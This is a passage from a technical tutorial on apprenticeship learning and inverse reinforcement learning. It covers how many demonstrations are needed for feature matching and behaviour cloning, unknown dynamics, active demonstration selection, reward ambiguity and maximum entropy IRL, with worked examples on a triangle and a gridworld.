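Past this point, more rounds can make the match worse. If eight of the ten recordings go to A, the estimate is $(0.8, 0.2)$. A learner that happens to be at $(0.7, 0.3)$ has matched the expert perfectly, and further rounds will pull it away from the expert and towards the estimate. Stopping makes sense when the optimisation error is somewhat below the likely sampling error, because it then adds little to the total error.

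### Choosing a method

When the dynamics are known and a solver can handle one variable per state–action pair, LPAL is the natural first choice, especially with many features. If the expert may be far from optimal, LPAL also needs the second, tie-breaking program.

MWAL suits a designer who trusts the signs of the features more than they trust the expert, and who has a fast planner but a problem too large for the linear program. Speed is a reason to choose MWAL only when there are very many features.

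If the signs are uncertain and there are only a few demonstrations, the projection method is simple and accurate enough. Away steps or max-margin are worth the extra bookkeeping when each planning step is slow but nearly exact and the learner knows $\mu_E$ precisely, for example when the expert is a program that can be run as often as needed. If the learner cannot complete even one full planning step, it has to use the small-step methods, and the number of episodes it must run matters more than the number of rounds.

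## How many demonstrations and how much interaction are needed

Every method so far starts from the estimate $\hat\mu_E$ unless it is given $\mu_E$ directly. This estimate is an average over recorded trajectories, so the number of demonstrations needed depends on how quickly the average converges.

### A bound from Hoeffding's inequality

Take $m$ independent trajectories. For feature $i$, each trajectory gives a discounted total between 0 and $H$, and $\hat\mu_E(i)$ is the average of these totals. Hoeffding's inequality limits how far an average of independent, bounded numbers strays from its mean:

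$$\Pr\big(|\hat\mu_E(i) - \mu_E(i)| > t\big) \le 2e^{-2mt^2/H^2}.$$

The learner needs all $k$ features to be accurate at once. By the union bound, the chance that at least one of them is off by more than $t$ is at most the sum of the separate chances, $2k\,e^{-2mt^2/H^2}$. Setting this equal to $\delta$ and solving for $m$ gives

$$m \ge \frac{H^2}{2t^2}\ln\frac{2k}{\delta}.$$

What remains is the choice of $t$. Abbeel and Ng set aside half of the error $\varepsilon$ for sampling and measure it by Euclidean distance. If every coordinate is within $\varepsilon/(2\sqrt k)$ of the truth, the distance is at most $\varepsilon/2$, and substituting this value of $t$ gives their theorem:

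$$m \ge \frac{2kH^2}{\varepsilon^2}\ln\frac{2k}{\delta}.$$

If the largest coordinate is what counts, $t = \varepsilon/2$ is enough and the factor $k$ disappears. The bound of Syed and Schapire has this form with 18 in place of 2, because their features range from $-1$ to 1 and they require each coordinate to be accurate to $\varepsilon/3$. With $\gamma = 0.9$, $\varepsilon = 1$ and $\delta = 0.05$, the bounds ask for these numbers of trajectories:

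| Features | Abbeel and Ng | Syed and Schapire | Largest coordinate, with the constant 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 12,000 | 10,800 | 1,200 |
| 64 | 100,000 | 14,100 | 1,570 |

Syed and Schapire did not present this as an advantage of their algorithm. They believed that the same analysis covers the projection method, and cited a personal communication from Abbeel. It is easy to see why when $\hat\mu_E$ lies inside the feature expectation polytope. For weights with $\|w\|_1 \le 1$,

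$$|w \cdot (\mu(\psi) - \mu_E)| \le \|\mu(\psi) - \hat\mu_E\|_2 + \|\hat\mu_E - \mu_E\|_\infty.$$

The optimiser controls the first term. Only the second depends on the demonstrations, and it needs no factor of $k$. When the estimate lies outside the polytope, though, the projection method converges to the nearest achievable point in Euclidean distance. That point's largest coordinate error can exceed the estimate's by a factor of order $\sqrt k$ in bad cases. A learner that minimises the largest coordinate difference instead, such as MWAL with both signs of each feature, keeps the better bound.

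The factor $k$ can also be removed under the Euclidean norm. It comes from allowing feature vectors as long as $\sqrt k$, but the gridworld's block features always have length 1. For these features, McDiarmid's inequality, which is related to Hoeffding's but can bound the length of a whole vector, gives a requirement of about 3,000 trajectories in the table's setting, whether there are 64 blocks or 6,400.

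None of these bounds contains the number of states or actions, because the learner is estimating $k$ averages and each recording contributes to all of them, whichever states it visits. The horizon $H$ and the error $\varepsilon$ appear only as the ratio $H/\varepsilon$, so the horizon doesn't matter if we measure the error as a fraction of the largest possible value.

The bounds are loose, as usual. On the triangle, where $k = 2$ and $H = 2$, Abbeel and Ng's theorem requires about 780 demonstrations when $\varepsilon = 0.3$ and $\delta = 0.05$. No feature total on the triangle exceeds 1, so we could use 1 in place of $H$, which would reduce the number to about 195. For Expert 1, about 70 demonstrations would bring the estimate within 0.15 of the truth with 95% probability.

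### What a learner cannot do from features alone

Halving the error takes four times as many demonstrations in all of these bounds. For a learner that sees only the features of the expert's behaviour, Moulin and colleagues determine whether this is a weakness of Hoeffding's inequality or of learning from averages.

Their expert samples are smaller than trajectories. Each one is the feature vector of a single step, drawn with probability proportional to its discounted share of the expert's time. The weights may have Euclidean length up to $W$. Leaving out logarithms, their algorithm needs

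$$\frac{W^2H^2}{\varepsilon^2} \text{ expert samples} \qquad \text{and} \qquad \frac{d^3H^{9/2}}{\varepsilon^2} \text{ episodes of interaction},$$

where $d$ counts the features that describe the reward together with those that describe the transitions. They also prove that no algorithm can improve on the order of the first number, even if it knows the dynamics perfectly.

The proof uses two worlds with the same two states, X and Y, and the same dynamics. With $\gamma = 0.9$, every action moves to the other state with probability $1/9$, except that one special action makes leaving X slightly less likely, say by 0.01. In the first world, X has reward $W$ and the expert always takes the special action. In the second, Y has that reward and the expert never takes the special action. The learner must work out which world it is in to decide whether to use the special action.

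The learner can tell the two worlds apart only by how often the expert is in X, which is 51.5% of the time in the first world and 50% in the second. This is like telling a slightly biased coin from a fair one. It takes about 11,000 samples to do so with 95% reliability, and a wrong decision loses about $0.155W$. Halving the 0.01 roughly halves this loss and roughly quadruples the number of samples, which is the $1/\varepsilon^2$ scaling. Recording whole sequences of states would not change the order of the sample count. The expert switches state only about once every nine steps and the effective horizon is ten, so one recording holds little more than a few independent samples.

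The lower bound on interaction uses a different pair of states. The learner knows $\mu_E$ exactly, and therefore which state is good, but it doesn't know which of the $|A|$ actions keeps it there slightly longer than the others. To find that action, it has to try every action many times, which takes on the order of $dH^2/\varepsilon^2$ episodes. The algorithm needs $d^2H^{5/2}$ times as many, a factor of about 32,000 when $d$ and $H$ are both 10, so there is still much room for improvement in the dependence on $d$ and $H$, but not on $\varepsilon$.

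### When the learner also sees the actions

In the example with X and Y, observing the expert's action once would have been enough. Behavioural cloning learns from these actions, and *Toward the Fundamental Limits of Imitation Learning* (Rajaraman, Yang and colleagues, 2020) analyses how well it can perform. The paper considers episodes of $H$ steps with no discounting, a reward between 0 and 1 at each step, and a clone that keeps a separate rule for each step.

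For a deterministic expert the argument is short. Suppose the expert is in state $s$ at step $t$ with probability $p$. The chance that all $N$ demonstrations miss this situation and the expert then meets it in a new episode is $p(1-p)^N$, which is at most $1/(eN)$ for any $p$ (with $e$ the base of natural logarithms). There are $|S|$ states at each of $H$ steps, so a new episode contains an unrecorded situation with probability at most $|S|H/(eN)$. Until it meets one, the clone does exactly what the expert would do. Afterwards it can lose at most $H$. The expected shortfall is therefore at most

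$$\frac{|S|H^2}{eN}.$$

Halving the error now takes only twice as many demonstrations, because seeing a deterministic expert act once in a state reveals the action it always takes there. An estimate of an average, by contrast, improves only gradually as more data is added.

The square on $H$ comes from compounding errors. If a clone has a 1% chance of erring at each step and never recovers from its first error, it loses 37 of 100 steps on average, compared with one if it recovered immediately. Rajaraman and colleagues prove that, without further assumptions, every learner incurs the $|S|H^2/N$ loss on some problem, even if it can run its own policy and ask the expert what to do in every state it reaches.

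Knowing the dynamics does help. The paper's algorithm, MIMIC-MD, copies the expert in recorded states and, in the others, chooses actions that bring its pattern of visits close to the expert's. Its shortfall is at most of order $|S|H^{3/2}/N$, an improvement by a factor of 10 when $H = 100$. The paper also proves that no learner can guarantee a shortfall of lower order than $|S|H/N$ on every problem in this setting.

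Foster, Block and Misra (2024), in *Is Behavior Cloning All You Need?*, found that part of the dependence on $H$ came from giving the clone a separate rule for each step. Suppose instead that the clone uses one policy throughout, picks it from a finite set $\Pi$ that contains the expert's, and maximises the probability it assigns to the recorded actions. For a deterministic expert the shortfall is then at most of order

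$$\frac{H\ln(|\Pi|/\delta)}{N},$$

which, as a fraction of the total reward, does not depend on the horizon at all. In their tests with a simulated walking robot and an Atari game, lengthening the episodes did not make the clones' relative performance any worse.

### Experts who act at random

The comparison is less clear when the expert randomises. Rajaraman and colleagues keep nearly the same $1/N$ rate for such experts when the states can be listed in a table, but Foster and colleagues prove that the shortfall can shrink as slowly as $1/\sqrt N$. The first result bounds the average shortfall over all possible sets of recordings, while the second concerns the shortfall from a single set. On the triangle, a clone of Expert 1 goes to A as often as the recordings did. Averaged over all possible sets, that is exactly 70%, so the expected shortfall is zero. But with ten recordings, the clone's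 share of A is typically off by 14 percentage points in either direction. Lucky and unlucky sets cancel in the average, which doesn't help someone who has only one set.

If the randomness is noise that the learner would like to remove, things get harder still. *Behavior Cloning is Not All You Need* tackles this case: *Behavior Cloning is Not All You Need* (2026) proves that a learner can need on the order of

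$$\frac{\eta H}{(1-\eta)^2\varepsilon^2}$$

trajectories to do as well as the noise-free expert, where $\eta$ is the noise level, even when it can interact with the expert during training.

Continuous actions cause a different problem. A clone's steering angle will never exactly equal the driver's, so counting exact matches is useless. *Understanding Behavior Cloning with Action Quantization* (2026) describes earlier work showing that neither counting matches nor using the logarithmic loss is enough to imitate a deterministic expert in a deterministic, continuous environment. The fast rate for deterministic experts therefore can't be assumed to hold for a real car unless the controls are discrete or the dynamics keep small errors from growing.

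### When matching features needs fewer demonstrations

The table leaves out constants and logarithms of $1/\varepsilon$ and $1/\delta$, and uses the same $H$ for the effective horizon and the episode length. The rows for cloning and MIMIC-MD assume a deterministic expert.

| Learner | Sees | Knows the dynamics | Demonstrations |
|---|---|---|---|
| Feature matching, largest coordinate | features | yes | $H^2\ln k/\varepsilon^2$ |
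| Moulin and colleagues | features of single steps | no, but interacts | $W^2H^2/\varepsilon^2$ samples |
| Cloning, separate rule per step | states and actions | no | $\lvert S\rvert H^2/\varepsilon$ |
| Cloning, one policy from $\Pi$ | states and actions | no | $H\ln\lvert\Pi\rvert/\varepsilon$ |
| MIMIC-MD | states and actions | yes | $\lvert S\rvert H^{3/2}/\varepsilon$ |

Cloning needs fewer demonstrations than feature matching when the tolerated error $\varepsilon$ is small enough, but that threshold can be very low. On the grid of 128 by 128 squares with four actions, $\ln|\Pi|$ is $16384 \times \ln 4$, or about 22,700. For an error of a tenth of the value range, the bounds require about 227,000 demonstrations for cloning and about 1,570 for feature matching. Cloning's bound is lower only when the tolerated error is below 0.07% of the range. This is consistent with the experiment in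 which the mimic needed far more demonstrations than the feature matcher.

Cloning needs fewer demonstrations than feature matching if the expert's policy is simpler than the reward. Suppose a designer can narrow a driver's policy down to 1,000 candidates, while the reward might depend on any of 15 features. For the same error of a tenth of the range, cloning then needs about 100 demonstrations and feature matching about 1,280. The choice of method should therefore depend on whether the expert's reward or policy is easier to describe. Abbeel and Ng assumed that the reward is easier to describe for driving, and a list of rules for where to turn throughout a city would indeed be very long.

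Cloning gives a learner no guidance in states the expert never visits. Viano and colleagues use this to derive a lower bound for every learner that works from recordings alone. In their construction, the expert starts at a junction where one of two actions leads to a trap, and always takes the other. The demonstrations never show which action is best inside the trap, so the learner cannot tell which of two possible reward vectors is correct. The expert's values are linear in known features throughout, but this simple structure does not help a learner that has only recordings and enters the trap by mistake.

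### Unknown dynamics

The number of demonstrations that feature matching needs does not depend on the number of states, but this assumes that the learner already knows the dynamics. A learner that does not know them must estimate the transition probabilities.

Syed and Schapire estimate the transitions from the demonstrations, but only for state–action pairs that the expert visited often. Their learner assumes that every other pair leads to a "dead state" from which there is no return. If the dead state has the lowest possible value on every feature, it is the worst state under every allowed reward, so any plan performs at least nearly as well in reality as in this pessimistic model. The expert seldom uses the other pairs, so the expert's performance is almost the same in the model as in reality.

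They need a number of trajectories of order

$$\frac{|S|^3|A|}{8\varepsilon^3}\ln\frac{|S|^3|A|}{\delta\varepsilon} + |S||A|\ln\frac{2|S||A|}{\delta}$$

to add an error of order $\varepsilon$. Taken at face value, that is about 130 million for a 5 by 5 grid with four actions and $\varepsilon = 0.1$. Nobody should read this as a practical estimate, but the $|S|^3$ shows what the known model was worth.

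Pessimism also limits what the learner can discover. If the triangle had a fourth destination at $(1, 0.5)$ and the expert always went to A, the learner would never find out that the fourth destination is at least as good as A, because its model would send the action leading there to the dead state.

A learner that can interact should make the opposite assumption. The algorithm of Moulin and colleagues pretends that poorly explored actions may lead to a "heaven" state with the maximum reward forever. Planning then steers the learner towards those actions, and the new data replace the fantasy with an estimate. (It also adds a bonus to the reward of uncertain actions, as Online Apprenticeship Learning does.)

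Li and colleagues use optimism in yet another form. Their algorithm, MB-AIL, keeps every candidate model of the transitions that explains the data almost as well as the best one. In each round it picks a policy and a model together, choosing the pair that promises the most reward, and runs the policy. A separate no-regret algorithm updates the reward from the demonstrations. Leaving out logarithms, they prove bounds of

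$$\frac{\sigma_E^2\ln|\mathcal R|}{\varepsilon^2} \text{ demonstrations} \qquad \text{and} \qquad \frac{\sigma^2 d_E\ln|\mathcal P|}{\varepsilon^2} \text{ episodes}.$$

Here $\mathcal R$ and $\mathcal P$ are the sets of candidate rewards and transition models, and $d_E$ measures how many different observations it takes to identify a model. The bounds are called second-order because they depend on $\sigma_E^2$, the variance of the expert's total reward across episodes, and $\sigma^2$, the corresponding variance for the policies that the learner runs.

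The triangle shows why variance matters. If only the first feature counts, Expert 1 earns 1 in 70% of runs and 0 otherwise, a variance of 0.21. An expert who always goes to A has no variance, so one demonstration gives $\mu_E$ exactly. Hoeffding's inequality uses only the range of possible totals, so it gives the same number of demonstrations for both experts. The slow $1/\varepsilon^2$ rate comes from noisy returns, and a nearly deterministic expert in a nearly deterministic environment needs far fewer demonstrations than the inequality gives.

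For a randomising expert, Foster and colleagues give the same bound for cloning, but with $\ln|\Pi|$ in place of $\ln|\mathcal R|$. Interaction therefore makes the bound depend on the complexity of the reward class instead of the policy class, but does not improve its dependence on $\varepsilon$.

Li and colleagues also prove lower bounds on the demonstrations and interaction needed. The lower bound on demonstrations, $\sigma_E^2/\varepsilon^2$, matches the number MB-AIL needs except for $\ln|\mathcal R|$. The lower bound on interaction is of order $\sigma^2(\ln|\mathcal P|)^2e^{-N}/\varepsilon^2$, where $N$ is the number of demonstrations. With ten demonstrations, the factor $e^{-N}$ is below 0.00005. Their claim that MB-AIL uses the smallest possible amount of interaction therefore holds only when the learner has few demonstrations. How far more demonstrations could replace interaction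 remains open.

### A faster rate for a different objective

*Provable Benefits of Regularization* (Zhou, Li and colleagues, September 2026) achieves a rate of $1/\varepsilon$ for both demonstrations and interaction, even when the expert randomises. It adds two penalties to the game between policy and reward, one on the policy's deviation from a fixed reference policy and one on the size of the reward.

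We can see where the speed comes from by adding the second penalty to ordinary feature matching. Let $d = \mu_E - \mu(\psi)$ and let the reward player choose any weights at all, at a cost of $\tfrac{\alpha}{2}\|w\|_2^2$. The best choice is $w = d/\alpha$, and

$$\max_w\Big(w \cdot d - \frac{\alpha}{2}\|w\|_2^2\Big) = \frac{\|d\|_2^2}{2\alpha}.$$

The learner's score is now proportional to the squared distance between its feature expectations and the expert's. With $N$ demonstrations, the distance still shrinks as $1/\sqrt N$, so the score shrinks as $1/N$. With $\alpha = 1$, a score of 0.01 corresponds to a distance of 0.14, and the learner may lose that much under a reward whose weight vector has length 1.

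The theorem of Zhou and colleagues is much harder to prove than this, because their learner does not know the dynamics and both players learn from noisy data. But the same caution applies, and they say that their result does not contradict the lower bounds for ordinary imitation. They note that entropy-regularised IRL also has a $1/N$ rate, again for its own objective. Someone who cares about the expert's unpenalised reward should still plan for $1/\varepsilon^2$ in the worst case.

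### Choosing which demonstrations to request

All the bounds above assume that the learner does not choose which demonstrations it receives. An expert who drives well rarely skids, so ordinary recordings contain little about skids, and it may be better to ask for a demonstration that starts in one.

Bajgar, Gould and colleagues (2025), in *PAC Apprenticeship Learning with Bayesian Active Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, study a learner that is given the dynamics and can choose the starting state of each demonstration. It starts with a probability distribution over rewards and updates it after each demonstration. The expert is good but not perfect, and takes action $a$ in state $s$ with probability proportional to $e^{\beta Q^*(s,a)}$, where $Q^*(s,a)$ is the value of taking $a$ and acting optimally afterwards. The learner is also given $\beta$, which sets how reliable the expert is.

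The aim is to find, with probability at least $1-\delta$, a policy whose value is within $\varepsilon$ of the best possible. A policy meets this target if it gives up less than $(1-\gamma)\varepsilon$ in every state, since discounted losses of that size add up to at most $\varepsilon$. The learner therefore classifies each alternative to its current choice of action as no better, better by less than $(1-\gamma)\varepsilon$, or better by at least that much. It then requests the demonstration expected to be most informative about this classification.

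Simpler rules can fail. One that Kweon and colleagues proposed in 2023 selects demonstrations that pass through states where the expert's next action is hardest to predict. Bajgar and colleagues tested it on a grid with a "jail" that nobody can leave. No action in jail is better than any other, so the expert chooses at random and its actions stay unpredictable. The rule kept selecting demonstrations from jail, which provided no useful information. The rule that Bajgar and colleagues propose avoids the jail because no demonstration from there could change the classification.

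They also bound the expected number of demonstrations their rule needs to reach the target, the first such bound for active learning from a noisy expert. The proof relies on the learner choosing, in each state, the action most likely to be optimal. This ensures that until the policy reaches the target, there is still some state where a demonstration is informative.

This is compatible with the result of Rajaraman and colleagues that asking the expert questions doesn't help in the worst case, because their setting is harder. Their learner doesn't know the dynamics, can ask only about states it reaches, and has no basis for generalizing from one state to another. In the jail grid, only the rewards of mud, water and lava are unknown, so a single well-chosen demonstration is informative about every square of the same kind.

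Requested demonstrations do not belong in the average $\hat\mu_E$, because they do not start where the expert would normally start. Interpreting them, unlike matching features, requires a model of how the expert's actions depend on the reward, including how often the expert makes mistakes.

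## Whether the expert's reward is recovered

The guarantees for feature matching cover only the learner's performance, and Abbeel and Ng say that their algorithm may never recover the expert's reward. But learning a reward was appealing partly because reinforcement learning treats the reward as "the most succinct, robust, and transferable definition of the task". A learner with the right reward could plan well in places where the expert's behaviour would no longer work.

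### Many rewards fit the same behaviour

In *Algorithms for Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, Ng and Russell (2000) described all the rewards that make a given policy optimal and named degeneracy as a key difficulty. The simplest degenerate reward is zero everywhere, which makes every policy optimal, including the expert's.

On the triangle we can write down the whole set. An expert who always goes to A is optimal whenever $w_1 \ge w_2$ and $w_1 \ge 0$, which covers three eighths of all directions for the weights. The second feature could be nearly as good as the first, worthless or harmful. Expert 1, who divides runs between A and B, is optimal only if the two weights are equal and not negative. The 70:30 split doesn't narrow the weights further, because an optimal expert who is indifferent between A and B could choose any split. Expert 2 is optimal only under $w = 0$.

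Ng and Russell responded by preferring rewards under which the expert's choice beats the alternatives by a wide margin. If each weight is between $-1$ and 1, the margin for the expert who always goes to A is widest when $w_1 = 1$ and $w_2 \le 0$. This rule excludes weights of $(1, 0.9)$, although an expert with those weights would also always go to A.

Another source of ambiguity has nothing to do with ties or zeros. Take any function $f$ of the state, and add $\gamma f(s') - f(s)$ to the reward for each move from $s$ to $s'$. Along a trajectory the additions cancel in pairs:

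$$\sum_{t=0}^{\infty}\gamma^t\big(\gamma f(s_{t+1}) - f(s_t)\big) = -f(s_0).$$

Potential-based shaping changes every policy's value by the same amount, so the ranking of policies stays the same. Ng, Harada and Russell (1999) gave it this name in *Policy Invariance under Reward Transformations*. They proved that shaping the reward this way and multiplying it by a positive constant are the only changes guaranteed to preserve the optimal policy without further assumptions about the environment.

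More demonstrations do not help with any of this. Cao, Cohen and Szpruch (2021) point out in *Identifiability in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* that the reward remains undetermined even when the learner knows the optimal behaviour perfectly.

### What the weights inside each algorithm mean

The projection method's weights are the remaining gap to the expert, so they shrink to zero as the learner succeeds. For Expert 1, starting from C, the first four weight vectors are:

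| Planning step | Weights | Length | Second weight divided by first |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | (0.7, 0.3) | 0.762 | 0.43 |
| 2 | (0, 0.3) | 0.300 | first weight is zero |
| 3 | (0.141, 0.099) | 0.172 | 0.70 |
| 4 | (0.062, 0.135) | 0.148 | 2.2 |

If Expert 1 is optimal, the ratio in the last column should be 1. If a designer stopped at a distance of 0.148 and kept the last weights as "the expert's reward", a learner with that reward would go to B every time, whereas Expert 1 goes there in 30% of runs.

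The ratio does approach 1 if the run continues. After each move, the remaining gap is perpendicular to the line along which the running point just moved. Near the slanted side, these lines are almost parallel to it, so the gap becomes almost perpendicular to the side. After a hundred planning steps, the direction is within about 4 degrees of the correct one. But this happens only because the slanted side has a single perpendicular direction. If the expert always goes to A, the expert's point is a corner, and the recovered weights depend on where the algorithm starts. It uses the weights $(1, 0)$ if it starts from C and $(1, -1)$ if it starts from B. Both runs reach A in one step and stop, so they learn the same policy from the same expert, but the second feature looks worthless in the first run and harmful in the second.

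Max-margin weights usually have length 1, so they do not shrink to zero, but they only separate the expert from the policies found so far. In GAIL, the reward $-\log D$ stops distinguishing between actions once the learner matches the expert, because the classifier then outputs $\tfrac12$ everywhere.

MWAL's weights have a clearer meaning when averaged over the rounds. The proof of its bound also shows that, under the average weights, the expert's shortfall from optimal is close to $v^*$, the smallest shortfall under any allowed reward. LPAL's multipliers have the same property. In the five rounds against Expert 2, MWAL's weights average exactly $(0.5, 0.5)$, the allowed reward under which Expert 2 comes closest to optimal. Such a reward solves the IRL problem, but when the expert always goes to A, it is only one of many solutions.

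Abbeel and Ng published the weights behind each of their learned driving styles. They noted that the weights generally make intuitive sense, although the theory guarantees nothing about them. In the nice style, collisions have a weight of $-0.077$, the right lane has $0.032$, the other two lanes have about $0.008$ each, and both verges have negative weights. In the nasty style, collisions have a weight of $+0.234$.

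The middle-lane style shows that such weights can't be trusted to rank places the demonstrator never drove. The middle lane has a weight of 0.81, the left lane $-0.28$ and the right lane $-0.51$, while the verges have $-0.01$ and $-0.02$. The demonstrator never left the middle lane, so any weights that rank it far above the rest would explain the drive. If roadworks closed the middle lane, a planner using these weights would drive off the road rather than use another lane.

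### Maximum entropy IRL

Feature matching is ambiguous about behaviour as well as rewards, since many policies can share the same feature expectations. *Maximum Entropy Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Ziebart, Maas and colleagues, 2008) resolves both ambiguities by choosing the probability distribution over paths with the highest entropy, a measure of randomness, among those that match the expert's average features. Any other choice would favour some paths without support from the features.

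To find this distribution, let $f_\zeta$ be the feature totals of path $\zeta$, and maximise $-\sum_\zeta P(\zeta)\ln P(\zeta)$ subject to $\sum_\zeta P(\zeta) f_\zeta = \hat\mu_E$. Attaching a multiplier $w_i$ to the constraint for each feature and setting the derivative to zero gives

$$P(\zeta) = \frac{e^{w \cdot f_\zeta}}{Z(w)}, \qquad Z(w) = \sum_\zeta e^{w \cdot f_\zeta}.$$

The multipliers now play the part of reward weights. Paths with equal reward are equally likely, and each extra unit of reward makes a path $e \approx 2.7$ times as likely. The multipliers that satisfy the constraints are also those that make the recorded paths most probable, and the average log-probability has the gradient

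$$\nabla_w\big(w \cdot \hat\mu_E - \ln Z(w)\big) = \hat\mu_E - \sum_\zeta P(\zeta) f_\zeta.$$

This is the feature gap again. The projection method uses the gap as the weight vector, but maximum entropy IRL uses it as the update to the weight vector, so the weights stop changing when the gap reaches zero.

On the triangle, treat each destination as one path. The probabilities of A, B and C are then proportional to $e^{w_1}$, $e^{w_2}$ and 1. Matching Expert 2 requires

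$$w_1 = \ln\frac{0.5}{0.2} \approx 0.92, \qquad w_2 = \ln\frac{0.3}{0.2} \approx 0.41.$$

Exactly one reward now fits the expert whose behaviour no nonzero reward could explain before. No finite weights match Expert 1, however, because matching it requires giving C a probability of zero, which finite weights cannot do. Both weights grow without limit, while their difference $w_1 - w_2$ approaches $\ln(7/3) \approx 0.85$.

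These numbers describe Expert 2's preferences only if Expert 2 really picks each path with probability proportional to the exponential of its reward. Feature matching does not need that assumption, and someone who only wants to imitate the expert can treat the entropy rule as a tie-breaker. Under the assumption, the 20% of runs that end at C measure how weakly the expert prefers A. If Expert 2 instead goes to C because of a consistent misunderstanding, the weights are wrong no matter how many runs the learner records.

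The inferred reward also depends on how the expert's randomness is modelled. Ziebart and colleagues compare their maximum entropy model with one in which the expert chooses each action with probability proportional to $e^{Q^*(s,a)}$, which Bajgar and colleagues also use. Suppose three equally good routes lead from one place to another, and two of them share their first road. The maximum entropy model gives each route a probability of one third. The action-by-action model gives 50% to the separate route and 25% to each of the others. If a driver uses all three equally often, fitting the maximum entropy model gives the routes equal rewards, while fitting the action-by-action model gives the separate route a reward that is lower by $\ln 2 \approx 0.69$.

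Ziebart and colleagues tested the method on GPS recordings from 25 taxi drivers in Pittsburgh, covering over 100,000 miles. The road network had more than 300,000 segments, and 22 features described each route's road types, speeds, lanes and turns. They trained on 20% of the usable trips and predicted the routes of the other 7,403 from their start and end points.

| Model | Average distance shared with the real route | Trips with at least 90% shared |
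|---|---|---|
| Fastest route | 72.4% | 43.1% |
| Maximum margin planning (2006) | 75.3% | 46.6% |
| Action-by-action model | 77.7% | 50.8% |
| Maximum entropy | 78.8% | 53.0% |

The learned weights carried over to trips with new destinations, which is a modest kind of transfer. But the test measured route predictions, and nobody knows the drivers' true reward. The two models of randomness differ by only one to two percentage points, so these predictions are weak evidence of which model's reward is closer to the truth. In a workshop abstract, Ziebart, Bagnell and Dey claim near-expert performance even when the exact reward is "unrecoverable".

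When actions have random outcomes, the exact distribution over paths is usually impractical to compute. The 2008 method approximates it by assuming that the randomness has little effect on behaviour. A 2010 successor, maximum causal entropy IRL, instead maximises the entropy of the expert's action choices, since the expert does not choose the outcomes.

### How fast the weights converge

Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour (2026), in *Fast Rates for Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, work out how many demonstrations this approach needs. They consider episodes of fixed length, without discounting, and an expert who values randomness in its own actions. With $\mathcal{H}(\pi)$ for the expected total entropy of a policy's action choices and $\beta > 0$ for the importance of entropy, the learner minimises

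$$\hat L(w) = \max_\pi\big(w \cdot \mu(\pi) + \beta\,\mathcal{H}(\pi)\big) - w \cdot \hat\mu_E.$$

The first term is the best achievable score under $w$, and the second is the reward the recorded expert earned. Minimising their difference, the loss, finds the reward under which the recorded behaviour is closest to optimal. Without the entropy term, this would be the game from the earlier sections, and $w = 0$ would be a solution. With it, each $w$ has exactly one best policy, which takes every action with positive probability. The loss is convex, and its gradient is the learner's feature expectations minus the expert's. On the triangle with $\beta = 1$, the loss for Expert 2 is $\ln(1 + e^{w_1} + e^{w_2}) - 0.5w_1 - 0.3w_2$, up to a constant, and its minimum is at the weights found above.

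An alternative is maximum likelihood, which picks the $w$ whose best policy gives the recorded actions the highest probability. With unlimited data the two methods are equivalent, since their losses differ only by the factor $\beta$. With finite data they agree exactly when the dynamics are deterministic. When outcomes are random, an action may happen to succeed unusually often in the recordings. The extra successes are included in the expert's feature averages, whereas the likelihood depends only on the choice of action, given the state. Maximum likelihood therefore makes better use of the data, but the likelihood is generally not convex when outcomes are random, so an optimiser may get stuck in a local optimum.

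Their main theorem says that with $n$ demonstrations, two errors shrink in proportion to $1/n$:

- the squared error in the weights, $(\hat w - w^*)^\top \mathsf{H}\,(\hat w - w^*)$, where $w^*$ is the minimiser with unlimited data and $\mathsf{H}$ is the matrix of second derivatives of the loss there
- the excess Kullback–Leibler divergence, which measures how much worse the learned policy predicts the expert's trajectories than the best policy the model allows.

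Earlier bounds, including the one from Syed and Schapire, were of order $1/\sqrt n$ for the excess loss, which is $\beta$ times this excess divergence. The improvement to $1/n$ comes from the curvature of the loss. Let $\delta = \hat\mu_E - \mu_E$ be the sampling error, which is of order $1/\sqrt n$, and let $L$ be the loss with unlimited data. Then $\hat L(w) = L(w) - w \cdot \delta$, so sampling error only adds a linear term to the loss. Since $L$ is approximately quadratic near its minimum, this term moves the minimum by about $\mathsf{H}^{-1}\delta$. The move increases $L$ by about $\tfrac12\delta^\top \mathsf{H}^{-1}\delta$, which is of order $1/n$. Without using the curvature, one can show only that the loss rises by at most a multiple of $\|\delta\|$.

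The quadratic approximation works only if the curvature stays nearly constant around the minimum. Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour prove that the curvature changes slowly enough once $n$ passes a threshold, which rises as $\beta$ or the curvature falls. Unlike an earlier result on weight recovery, their proof doesn't require the demonstrations to cover every state.

For Expert 2 with $\beta = 1$, 100 demonstrations give an expected divergence of about 0.01. The weights, whose true values are 0.92 and 0.41, still have typical errors of 0.26 and 0.29, because these errors shrink only as $1/\sqrt{n}$.

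Weighting errors by $\mathsf{H}$ also hides those that have little effect on behaviour. For example, suppose an expert goes to A in 69% of runs, to B in 30% and to C in 1%. After 1,000 demonstrations, the typical error in $w_1$ is about 0.32, nearly four times as large as for Expert 2, but the error weighted by $\mathsf{H}$ is the same for both. The learner has seen C only about ten times, so it cannot estimate precisely how bad C is. Demonstrations from an expert who rarely makes mistakes are good for imitation but contain little information about how much reward those mistakes would lose.

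The theorem requires $\mathsf{H}$ to have positive curvature in every direction, which means any change to the weights must change the best policy. Two weight vectors produce the same behaviour exactly when their difference lies in a direction of zero curvature, and these directions do not depend on the weights. Abbeel and Ng's 64 block features fail the condition because they always sum to 1. Adding the same number to every weight changes every policy's value equally, so the learner cannot recover that number from demonstrations. The analysis still works if the learner ignores such directions.

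Even if the learner already knows the expert's weights to within an arbitrarily small region, every method has a squared error of at least order $\beta k/n$ with probability at least one half, for some weights in that region and sufficiently large $n$. The upper bound matches this lower bound up to logarithms when the dynamics are deterministic and the expert fits the model. When the dynamics are stochastic, random outcomes add noise to the feature averages, and the upper bound can be larger. Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour expect maximum likelihood to close this gap, but the maximum likelihood problem is then no longer convex. It is an open question whether any algorithm can be both statistically optimal and practical to compute under stochastic dynamics, even for small tables of states.

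The theorem also covers experts who do not fit the model, but $w^*$ is then only the best-fitting weight vector and need not be a reward the expert has. The work is entirely theoretical, so its thresholds and constants have not been tested on a practical problem.

### Why a matching reward may not transfer

Suppose the learner on the triangle starts in front of three buttons. The left button leads to A, the middle one to B and the right one to C. The problem now has two new features, one for being in A and one for pressing the left button at the start. The first feature has a discounted total of 1 for a learner that goes to A, and the second has the same total for a learner that presses left.

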